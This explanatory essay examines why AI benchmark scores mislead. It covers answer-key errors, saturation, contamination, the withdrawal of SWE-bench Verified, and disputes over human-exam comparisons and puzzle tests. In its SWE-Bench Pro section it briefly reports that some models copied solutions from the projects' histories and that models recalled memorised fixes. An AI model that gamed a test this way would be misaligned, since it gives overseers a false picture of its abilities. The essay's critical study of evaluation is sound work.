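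The score of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI found this to be the largest source of variation. Some hosts returned empty replies, cut answers short or rejected requests when too many arrived, and Epoch's experiment counted each failure as a wrong answer. On one host, gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. Such faults tended to be more common with newer models, which is unfortunate because people most want scores in the days after a release.

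### From the programming interface to the chatbot

Testers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, but most people use a chatbot on a website or in an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026) tested whether the two give the same results. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to the closest matching models on the API. They asked each question five times, always in a new chat.

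The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. For comparison, the API scores of GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points.

The order of the systems changed too. The rank correlation between API and chatbot results averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It was 0.11 on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects where all the scores fell between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but lost to it by less than one point in the chatbot.

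The hidden instructions that chatbots add to what the user types don't seem to explain the accuracy gap. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of these instructions to their API requests for five of the systems, the answers became less consistent, as they are in the chatbots, but the average size of the gap, ignoring direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. That figure is larger than 3.4 partly because the chatbot sometimes did better, so one can't correct an API score by subtracting a fixed amount.

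A simpler explanation than hidden instructions is that the chatbots may run a different version of the model from the one sold through the API. Companies do not say exactly which version their chatbots use. Wang and colleagues turned off web search and other tools where they could, so people who use those tools might get better answers than the study found. Their results are good evidence that an API score can fail to carry over to the product, but they do not show how large the gap would be on benchmarks the study did not test, such as GPQA Diamond.

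### Wrong answer keys

Experts who write hard questions sometimes list the wrong answer, and a model that answers correctly then gets no credit. If 8% of a benchmark's listed answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem would score 92%. According to labindex, a reference site for benchmarks, Epoch AI has estimated that about 8% of GPQA Diamond, or about 16 questions, may be invalid.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96%, above that supposed ceiling. There may be fewer faulty questions than estimated, or the model may have given the listed answer to some of them. This can happen, for instance, when the author's intention is obvious despite a misprint, when the author relied on a common misconception, or when the question and its answer were in the training data. Near the ceiling, a higher score may therefore mean that a model has become better at predicting the author's answer. Faulty questions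 matter less at lower scores. If 8% of questions are faulty, a model that can solve half the problems would lose about four points, and similar models would lose about as much.

Some benchmarks have far more errors. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and reported that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, were wrong or misleading according to published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check the answers fully. The benchmark's makers found disagreement on 18% of a health-related subset, and in a passage reproduced in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, they say the figure would be 25% if one dissenting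 expert were enough to flag a question.

The exam's makers probably made this worse by keeping only questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

FrontierMath needed the largest repair. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after human checking. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set. All scores rose after the corrections, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest. Older FrontierMath scores had therefore understated what the models could do, and it would be a mistake to treat the difference between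 an older score and one on the corrected set as progress.

Statistics can help find faulty questions. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do well on each question, so a question that strong models miss more often than weak ones is suspicious. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a method that uses such patterns to choose questions for experts to inspect. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it chose had problems. Because the method assumes a single ability, however, it may flag a good question that requires an unusual ability.

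### Saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest score that seems achievable. That ceiling may be below 100%, for instance because of errors in the answer key.

They measure saturation with an index *S* that compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty of that gap:

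*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. With the ordinary standard error, *S* is about 0.89 for the three leaders on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard, which are 0.75 points apart. Akhtar and colleagues classify an *S* of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

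The study's own calculations, though, use the square root of the number of questions, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. GPQA Diamond is then treated as having 14 questions, and its *S* rises to 0.99. This adjustment makes benchmarks more likely to count as saturated, which matters for the study's main finding that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation. When the full number of questions was used, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band of the study's five. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore approximate.

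Benchmarks in the study were less saturated if they had more questions, were newer or were written by experts, which gives some idea of what slows saturation. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks did this, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is not always a fault. If the questions are good and the models answer nearly all of them correctly, the models may simply have mastered the task. A score of 95% on a saturated test can be good evidence that a model answers such questions well, but still be useless for deciding which of two models to buy.

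### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is hard to avoid because developers collect that data from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. It does not always raise a score, since training on a question may not help the model answer it. To find out whether contamination raised a score, testers have to compare the model's performance on questions that may have been in its training data with its performance on questions that could not have been.

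Testers can check whether a model is remembering answers by altering the old questions, such as by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem, renaming the people in it or adding an irrelevant detail. A model that works out the answer should cope with most such changes, while one that remembers the original answer will often repeat it. Testers can also write new questions after the model's training has finished, or use questions with known dates. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming problems by date, so testers can compare results on problems from before and after a model's training data ends.

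Both methods assume that the new questions are as hard as the old ones. One way to check is to include a model trained before the original benchmark came out. If its score drops as much as the other models' scores, the new questions are probably harder, and memorization is not needed to explain the drop.

The results so far suggest that contamination is common, but they rarely show how many points it adds to a score. For example, models did worse on newly written GSM8K problems, but *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked in a consistent order on GSM8K and GSM-Plus-mini, a collection of altered GSM8K problems. So even if memorization raised scores on the original problems, it did not greatly change how the models ranked.

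*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older programming benchmarks in which models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of the gap may not come from having seen similar problems in training, because common kinds of problems are both easier and more likely to appear in training data.

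A result for SWE-bench Verified is stronger evidence that models remember answers. According to a summary by theorydelta, an online guide, models did about three times better on it than on other collections of Python problems, and about six times better at naming the file that needed editing when they had no information about the project. That should be very hard unless the model remembers the fix.

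### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or a requested feature, along with the code from before the issue was resolved, and must edit the code to resolve it. Some hidden tests check that the change works, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the problem only if all the tests pass.

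Some of these tests rejected good solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem. It published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon regularly reported their scores in announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible, and published its answer that February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

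OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so working solutions that used a different name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two other bugs.

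About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a model that solved all the others and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The leading models were already within a few points of that score.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning included a fact from the project's release notes, that the parameter had been added around version 4.1. An able programmer who didn't know this would probably have failed.

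OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had the official solution and 15 turns to draw details out of each model, while another model checked for hints that gave too much away. For some problems, all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it does not show how many points they gained, and OpenAI did not estimate that. OpenAI still concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting them and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

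OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in July, after five months. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. If so, only about 70% are sound, and a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. This is partly because the tests for some problems check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The benchmark's faults can raise or lower a score, and nobody can correct for them without a list of the affected problems. Ganhotra complains that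 OpenAI announced its findings on both benchmarks without publishing such a list.

### What survives in a ranking

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of these criticisms but thinks they overlook how benchmarks have guided machine learning through decades of real progress, even though researchers broke the statistical rules by repeatedly testing on the same public data. His explanation is that rankings often carry over from one set of data to another even when the scores don't. Researchers can then use a benchmark to find out which of two methods is better, even if its scores are a poor estimate of how well either works.

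The best evidence that rankings hold when scores change comes from image recognition. Models scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet but kept their order. Hardt's group also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the important models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. In a more recent example, FrontierMath's rankings stayed broadly similar after its answers were corrected, according to backlist.

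Hardt does not claim that this holds automatically for language models. The models in the ImageNot experiment all learned from the same data, whereas language models learn from different data, and some developers include much more practice on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish such practice from contamination. A developer who trains a model on many multiple-choice science questions has not cheated, but the model may score higher than a better one that had less practice.

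Giving all the models the same practice can remove this advantage. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on the same practice questions for each benchmark. The average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on an average of about 76% of model pairs before the extra training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

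This supports Hardt's argument, but a buyer gets the models as released, and for those the agreement was only modest. Zhang and colleagues recommend their ranking to people who plan to train a model further for a particular task. They tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because larger ones would have cost too much to train. Outsiders usually can't repeat the procedure on the leading commercial models, and many benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, have too few questions to set aside for practice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* offers a partial solution by preparing models without separate training data, and this method made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree more closely.

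Rankings are also least dependable among close competitors, where people most want them. The four 2026 models with nearly equal scores on GPQA Diamond ranked in a very different order on Humanity's Last Exam, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the API with the chatbots. Even a perfect ranking does not show that the top model is good enough for a particular job.

### A launch claim with its context

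When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. As Ganhotra points out, the announcement did not describe the benchmark's composition or how anyone had checked it, and it included no results for other companies' models. Whether a lead of 4.6 points could be chance depends on the number of tasks. Treating the two scores as independent, the test would need about 750 tasks for the lead to be statistically significant, though a comparison task by task might manage with fewer. With the missing context, the claim would read:

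GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on OpenAI's internal coding test, and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI has not disclosed what the tasks are, how many there are or how it checked them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lead is larger than chance would produce. OpenAI reported no scores for other companies' models on this test.

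## Set tasks, open-ended work and tests designed for people

A score can mislead even if the answer key is right, the questions are new to the model and the lead is too large for chance, because it comes from exam-style problems and most work looks quite different. Readers also interpret exam results using what they know about the people who usually take exams, and that knowledge may not apply to a language model.

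### The features of a set task

Almost every item in a reasoning benchmark is a set task, a short, fully specified problem with a checkable answer. GPQA questions are typical. They contain only text and include everything the solver needs except knowledge of the subject. A program can mark the answer, and a mistake on one question has no effect on the next.

Open-ended work lacks most of these features. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a researcher who tried to get AI to do his job, including analysing a dataset and writing an article good enough to publish. The goal is unclear at the start, because the writer has to work out which interesting question the data can answer. Context may also be missing. If a column has gaps, perhaps only a colleague knows why, and the writer has to notice the problem and ask. An early decision to drop some of the data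 affects every later result. Editors may disagree about the article's quality. Mistakes can also do more harm than the half a point lost for a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, because a wrong figure in print can mislead thousands of readers.

Benchmark makers prefer set tasks because they are easy to grade and anyone can repeat the test. But Epoch AI argues that the classic approach is now obsolete. That approach was to write text-only problems that are easy to grade, that experts can solve in several hours, and on which experts still beat AI. Models now do so well on such problems that a new benchmark has to give up at least one of these four features.

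A set task can be hard for AI models just because it isn't text-only. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part is first used. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which seems to take people well under half an hour, though the test was informal and had no proper human baseline. For work that is hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using the judges a profession already has. In 2025, for example, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

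Many benchmarks have quickly become too easy for AI models. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and found that models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. The benchmarks below 80% are mostly recent partly because there is little reason to publish a new one that models can already solve. Deveci and Ataman also observe that scores often fall when a harder benchmark is introduced, and they suspect that models are getting better at particular benchmarks rather than at reasoning. However, lower scores on a harder benchmark don't by themselves show this, since a student who has learned algebra may still get lower marks at first in calculus.

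### The argument from human exams

Many set tasks come from exams for people, or resemble them. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on university admission tests and other exams with the scores of human candidates. Readers of such comparisons often reason as follows:

1. People who pass this exam have ability X.
2. The model passes the exam.
3. So the model has ability X.

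The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is only about people. The argument also needs a premise that models that pass the test tend to have X, as people who pass it do.

For people, the link between exam scores and wider ability depends on facts that exam writers can take for granted. A candidate has limited time and memory, so understanding a subject is often easier than memorising answers to everything that might come up. People who have one ability also tend to have others. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly remember what a client said an hour ago, so the exam doesn't test for that.

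Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point to another such fact, that people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

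*f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* together imply *f* = *f*\*.

In other words, anyone who misunderstands the concept would get at least one keystone question wrong. But a model's interpretation may lie outside *F*ₕ. The model could then answer every exam question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

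They write that human exams are valid tests for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. This condition is stronger than their definitions require, because an exam would still work if a model's misunderstandings were very strange but all led to wrong answers on it. A critic of the exam therefore has to show that models pass it and still misunderstand the concepts, not just that they make unusual mistakes.

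Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, reach a similar worry from the statistics of psychological testing. Psychologists fit a test to a particular population, and before they use it on another group they check for measurement invariance:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

Here *X* is the answers, *ξ* the trait, *g* the group, and *F* the distribution of the answers. The condition means that once we know a person's level of the trait, their group makes no difference to their likely answers. If it fails, the same score can mean different things in the two groups. For example, personality tests often include pairs of statements with opposite meanings. A model that agrees with every statement gets a total near the middle of the scale, where human averages often are, so its personality looks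 human.

GPQA, a science test, may have the same problem. Rein and colleagues found that the language models they tried scored about the same on the hardest questions as on the rest, even though experts outscored outsiders by a much wider margin on the hardest ones. This suggests that how hard a question was for people did not predict how hard it was for those models.

Human test theory usually treats mistakes as random slips that average out over many questions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that models' errors also shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the context. If a model does better when questions are phrased like exam questions, adding a thousand more in the same style will make its score more precise without removing the bias.

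These objections apply mainly to claims that go beyond the exam. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample. Sühr and colleagues allow that comparing models with people can be informative, as long as nobody assumes that a model and a person with equal scores have equal amounts of the same trait.

### Experiments on potemkin understanding

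Mancoridis and colleagues examined whether models pass such tests without understanding. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each one. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept by classifying examples, producing one under given constraints, and editing one so that it did or didn't qualify.

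The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but then failed on 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 28% of the examples, when guessing would have misclassified half. The paper reports this classification failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 corresponds to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

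*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. This is a good objection, since the experiment assumes that a correct definition shows understanding, which may be false even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address this by simulating longer exams, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. This helped only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten more questions right, and a model with 90% accuracy on each would get all ten right only about 35% of the time if its errors were independent.

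Another criticism in the reply is that no people took the tests. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends giving people the same items in the same words, because researchers often assume without direct evidence that people would do well. Mancoridis and colleagues instead give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Some labels are debatable too. For the psychology questions, experts judged 40 posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting", and other experts could easily disagree with them. Even so, according to the reply, people probably wouldn't fail as often as the models did.

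Newer models may well do better, though the study's early evidence is mixed. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples and later judge whether their own examples were valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. But more consistent answers did not always go with better use of concepts. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering, and classified examples slightly better. Yet R1 failed 52% of editing tasks, compared with 36% for V3.

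All of these models are now old, and there appears to be no published rerun on current ones. The results show that when these models defined a concept correctly, that was poor evidence that they could use it. They don't show how large the gap is today, or that people have no such gap.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a nervous student may fail despite knowing the subject. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that AI researchers readily attribute a model's success to something other than competence, but are usually slow to ask whether something other than a lack of competence caused its failure.

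In one study, people beat language models at grammar questions about deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the questions with no preparation. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, so the original failure had come from the way the models were tested.

Deciding what counts as part of the test can be harder. Models did well on letter puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which those models did badly without running code. That defence works only if counting is not part of reasoning by analogy.

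This kind of defence could excuse any failure if taken too far. It is convincing when someone identifies the obstacle, removes it and finds that the model then succeeds, as happened with the nested sentences. The defence may matter less for the strongest models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities and found the largest performance gaps in models with fewer parameters and less training data.

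Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's success because it used a method that people don't. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be able to add, because it would fail on sums outside the table. But a model that had learned a general method would be able to add, even if no person used that method. So a critic of the argument from human exams has to consider how well the model's method works on questions beyond the exam, not just whether it differs from a person's.

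### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), whose results many people took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. The team gave the models four kinds of puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one.

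Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to near zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. The most damaging criticism concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

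Lawsen also argued that models ran out of space for their answers, or stopped early to avoid very long ones. At about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, a 15-disk solution takes roughly 330,000 tokens, more than the output limits of 64,000 and 100,000 that Lawsen used in the calculation. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and textbook solutions to this puzzle are so common that the models may have been recalling one.

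The length argument works for 15 disks but not for eight, because the full eight-disk answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues pointed out in a revised version that the models typically made their first wrong move on the eight-disk puzzle after about 40 moves, long before they could have reached the token limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested puzzles of up to eight disks and found that no answer was cut off.

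Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few ways to avoid breaking the rules. The test had therefore caused the failures on large River Crossing puzzles, but the failures on the Tower of Hanoi were at least partly due to the models.

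Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and those with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion, noting that the models had mostly failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

The word "collapse" may still be too strong, because a score can fall sharply without an ability disappearing. If a model got each move right 99% of the time and never corrected itself, it would finish the five-disk puzzle about 73% of the time (0.99³¹) and the eight-disk puzzle about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵), even though it was just as accurate on each move. This calculation doesn't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues saw, such as the shorter reasoning on harder puzzles.

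Despite their papers' opposing titles, the two sides eventually agreed that the models could produce the method but could not reliably carry out hundreds of steps of it by hand. Shojaee and colleagues count careful execution as part of reasoning and compare the ban on running code to a mathematics exam without software. Lawsen counts knowing the method as the reasoning and calls the rest typing. Someone who only wants the puzzle solved would let the model write the program. Whether the result shows a failure of reasoning depends on which definition one adopts, and the puzzles can't settle which is right.

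### Trick questions and the meaning of a failure

Individual embarrassing mistakes get a lot of attention. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly misses one GSM8K question, and that some models advise walking to a nearby car wash to get your car cleaned. People make similar errors when they answer without thinking, and they get that GSM8K question wrong too. SimpleBench tries to measure such lapses systematically, and the best models came close to the average human score over about a year and a half.

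Epoch AI suspects that these lapses matter little in practice because models will often catch them during longer work. That is a guess, and a model that acts on its first answer may never catch them. Still, the lapses disprove little beyond the claim that a model never makes silly errors.

A single success shows that a problem is within a model's reach, provided the model didn't copy the answer, guess it or get help. A failure shows only that the model failed with that prompt, those tools and that much time. Other conditions might have produced a success, as they did for the nested sentences.

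Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems is attractive partly because the answers can't have been in the training data. A program can check the solutions, and a correct solution counts however the model found it, so there is no need to argue about what a human exam score means for a machine.

Showing that something is impossible requires a general argument. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three has no solution. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that language models of the usual design can't solve many step-by-step problems if they must answer immediately. Letting the model write out intermediate steps gets around this limit.

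If a model keeps failing after people have tried giving it better prompts, more time and suitable tools, it is reasonable to think it lacks the ability. A single success is weak evidence of how often the model will succeed, which matters more to someone who has to depend on it.

### The case for set tasks

Researchers may still need set tasks as well as tests on real work. Epoch AI considers tests on real work valuable but thinks they leave open the important question of why an AI system fails at a long job.

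Suppose a model writes a poor article from a dataset. It may have misread a chart, chosen the wrong statistical method, or forgotten an instruction from the day before, and the article often won't show which. A researcher can give the model the statistical problem separately, with all the information needed to solve it. If the model solves that problem and many like it, its statistical ability probably wasn't the cause.

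Set tasks also let researchers change one thing at a time. Shojaee and colleagues could add a disk without changing the rules, and could find the exact move at which a solution went wrong. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues could shorten the answers to test whether length was the problem. The critics could find the unsolvable puzzles because Shojaee and colleagues had stated the rules exactly. All of this would be much harder with a month of office work, during which the goal, the information and the people involved all change.

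A model can do well on every part of a job and still do the whole badly. *LabBench* found something like this in drug discovery, where agents had the knowledge they needed but rarely chose the right next experiment. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) found a related problem when models had to set out the laws of invented worlds. GPT-5.5 passed every check on the content of its laws in all five trials, but in three of them the set of laws was bloated, repetitive or missing the cross-references the instructions required.

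## What correlation with GPQA Diamond shows

Researchers who publish a new benchmark often report how closely its results agree with those of an established one. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on short logical inferences with words such as "if", "might" and "must". Almost all the models wrongly accepted, for example, that if the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they might be in both places at once. The models scored between 45% and 89.5% on inferences whose validity nobody disputes, where guessing would give 50%.

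Holliday and colleagues compared these scores with three other measures of the same models. The scores had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings from Chatbot Arena (where people vote on models' replies), 0.85 with MMLU (a broad test of academic subjects) and 0.75 with GSM8K (a school mathematics benchmark). They took this as support for the hypothesis that logical reasoning is related to "domain-general capabilities" and predicts them. They left open whether improving a model's logical reasoning would improve its other capabilities.

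GPQA Diamond now often serves as the established test in such comparisons. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A new benchmark ranks models much as GPQA Diamond does.
2. GPQA Diamond measures reasoning.
3. So the new benchmark measures reasoning.
4. So its scores matter in practice.

The argument also relies on two assumptions that people rarely state. Concluding that the new benchmark measures reasoning requires assuming that tests which rank models similarly measure the same thing. Applying that conclusion to practical use depends on a second assumption, that models which do better on reasoning tests also do better at work.

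### How researchers test agreement

Checking a new benchmark against trusted ones is called benchmark agreement testing. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) showed in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* that the result depends on which reference benchmarks, models and measure of agreement the testers choose. Another version of their paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, draws on more than 40 benchmarks and warns that the lack of a standard procedure can lead to invalid conclusions.

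Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten models, at a range of performance levels, because correlations from smaller sets change a lot with the models included. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which follows this advice with fifteen models, gives the standard error of a rank correlation as about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. With five models it would be about 0.5. Fifteen models are enough to tell strong agreement from none, but not to make much finer distinctions. For example, a correlation of 0.7 across fifteen models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

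The choice of reference matters because a new benchmark's scores can reflect the reference's quirks as well as what the reference is meant to measure. A good new benchmark might also rank today's best models differently from GPQA Diamond because GPQA Diamond's ranking of them is mostly due to chance. Comparing the new benchmark with several references would make either problem easier to notice.

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) judge a benchmark's quality partly by its agreement with others in the same domain. They measure agreement as the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) and call anything above 0.7 high. Of the 15 benchmarks they tested on 11 models, the mathematics competition AIME 2024 had the lowest agreement, at 0.52. It still got the highest overall quality score, because it separated the models well and stronger models seldom failed problems that weaker models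 from the same family had solved.

This result illustrates a drawback of rewarding agreement, because a benchmark is rated lower for detecting something the others miss. Qian and colleagues also compare benchmarks only within a domain, so their measure can't show whether a mathematics benchmark agrees more with other mathematics benchmarks than with tests of general knowledge.

### How a shared trend produces agreement

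Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase as children grow up. Similarly, scores on different tests can correlate across language models because newer and larger models tend to do better on most tests.

Suppose that two unrelated skills, say balancing chemical equations and writing rhyming verse, both improve with a model's release date. A model's scores on tests of the two skills are

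*X* = *T* + *E*₁ and *Y* = *T* + *E*₂

Here *T* is the trend that both skills follow, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are everything else that affects each score. *E*₁ and *E*₂ are independent of each other and of the trend, so the only thing the scores share is *T*. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ have the same variance, the correlation is

*r* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

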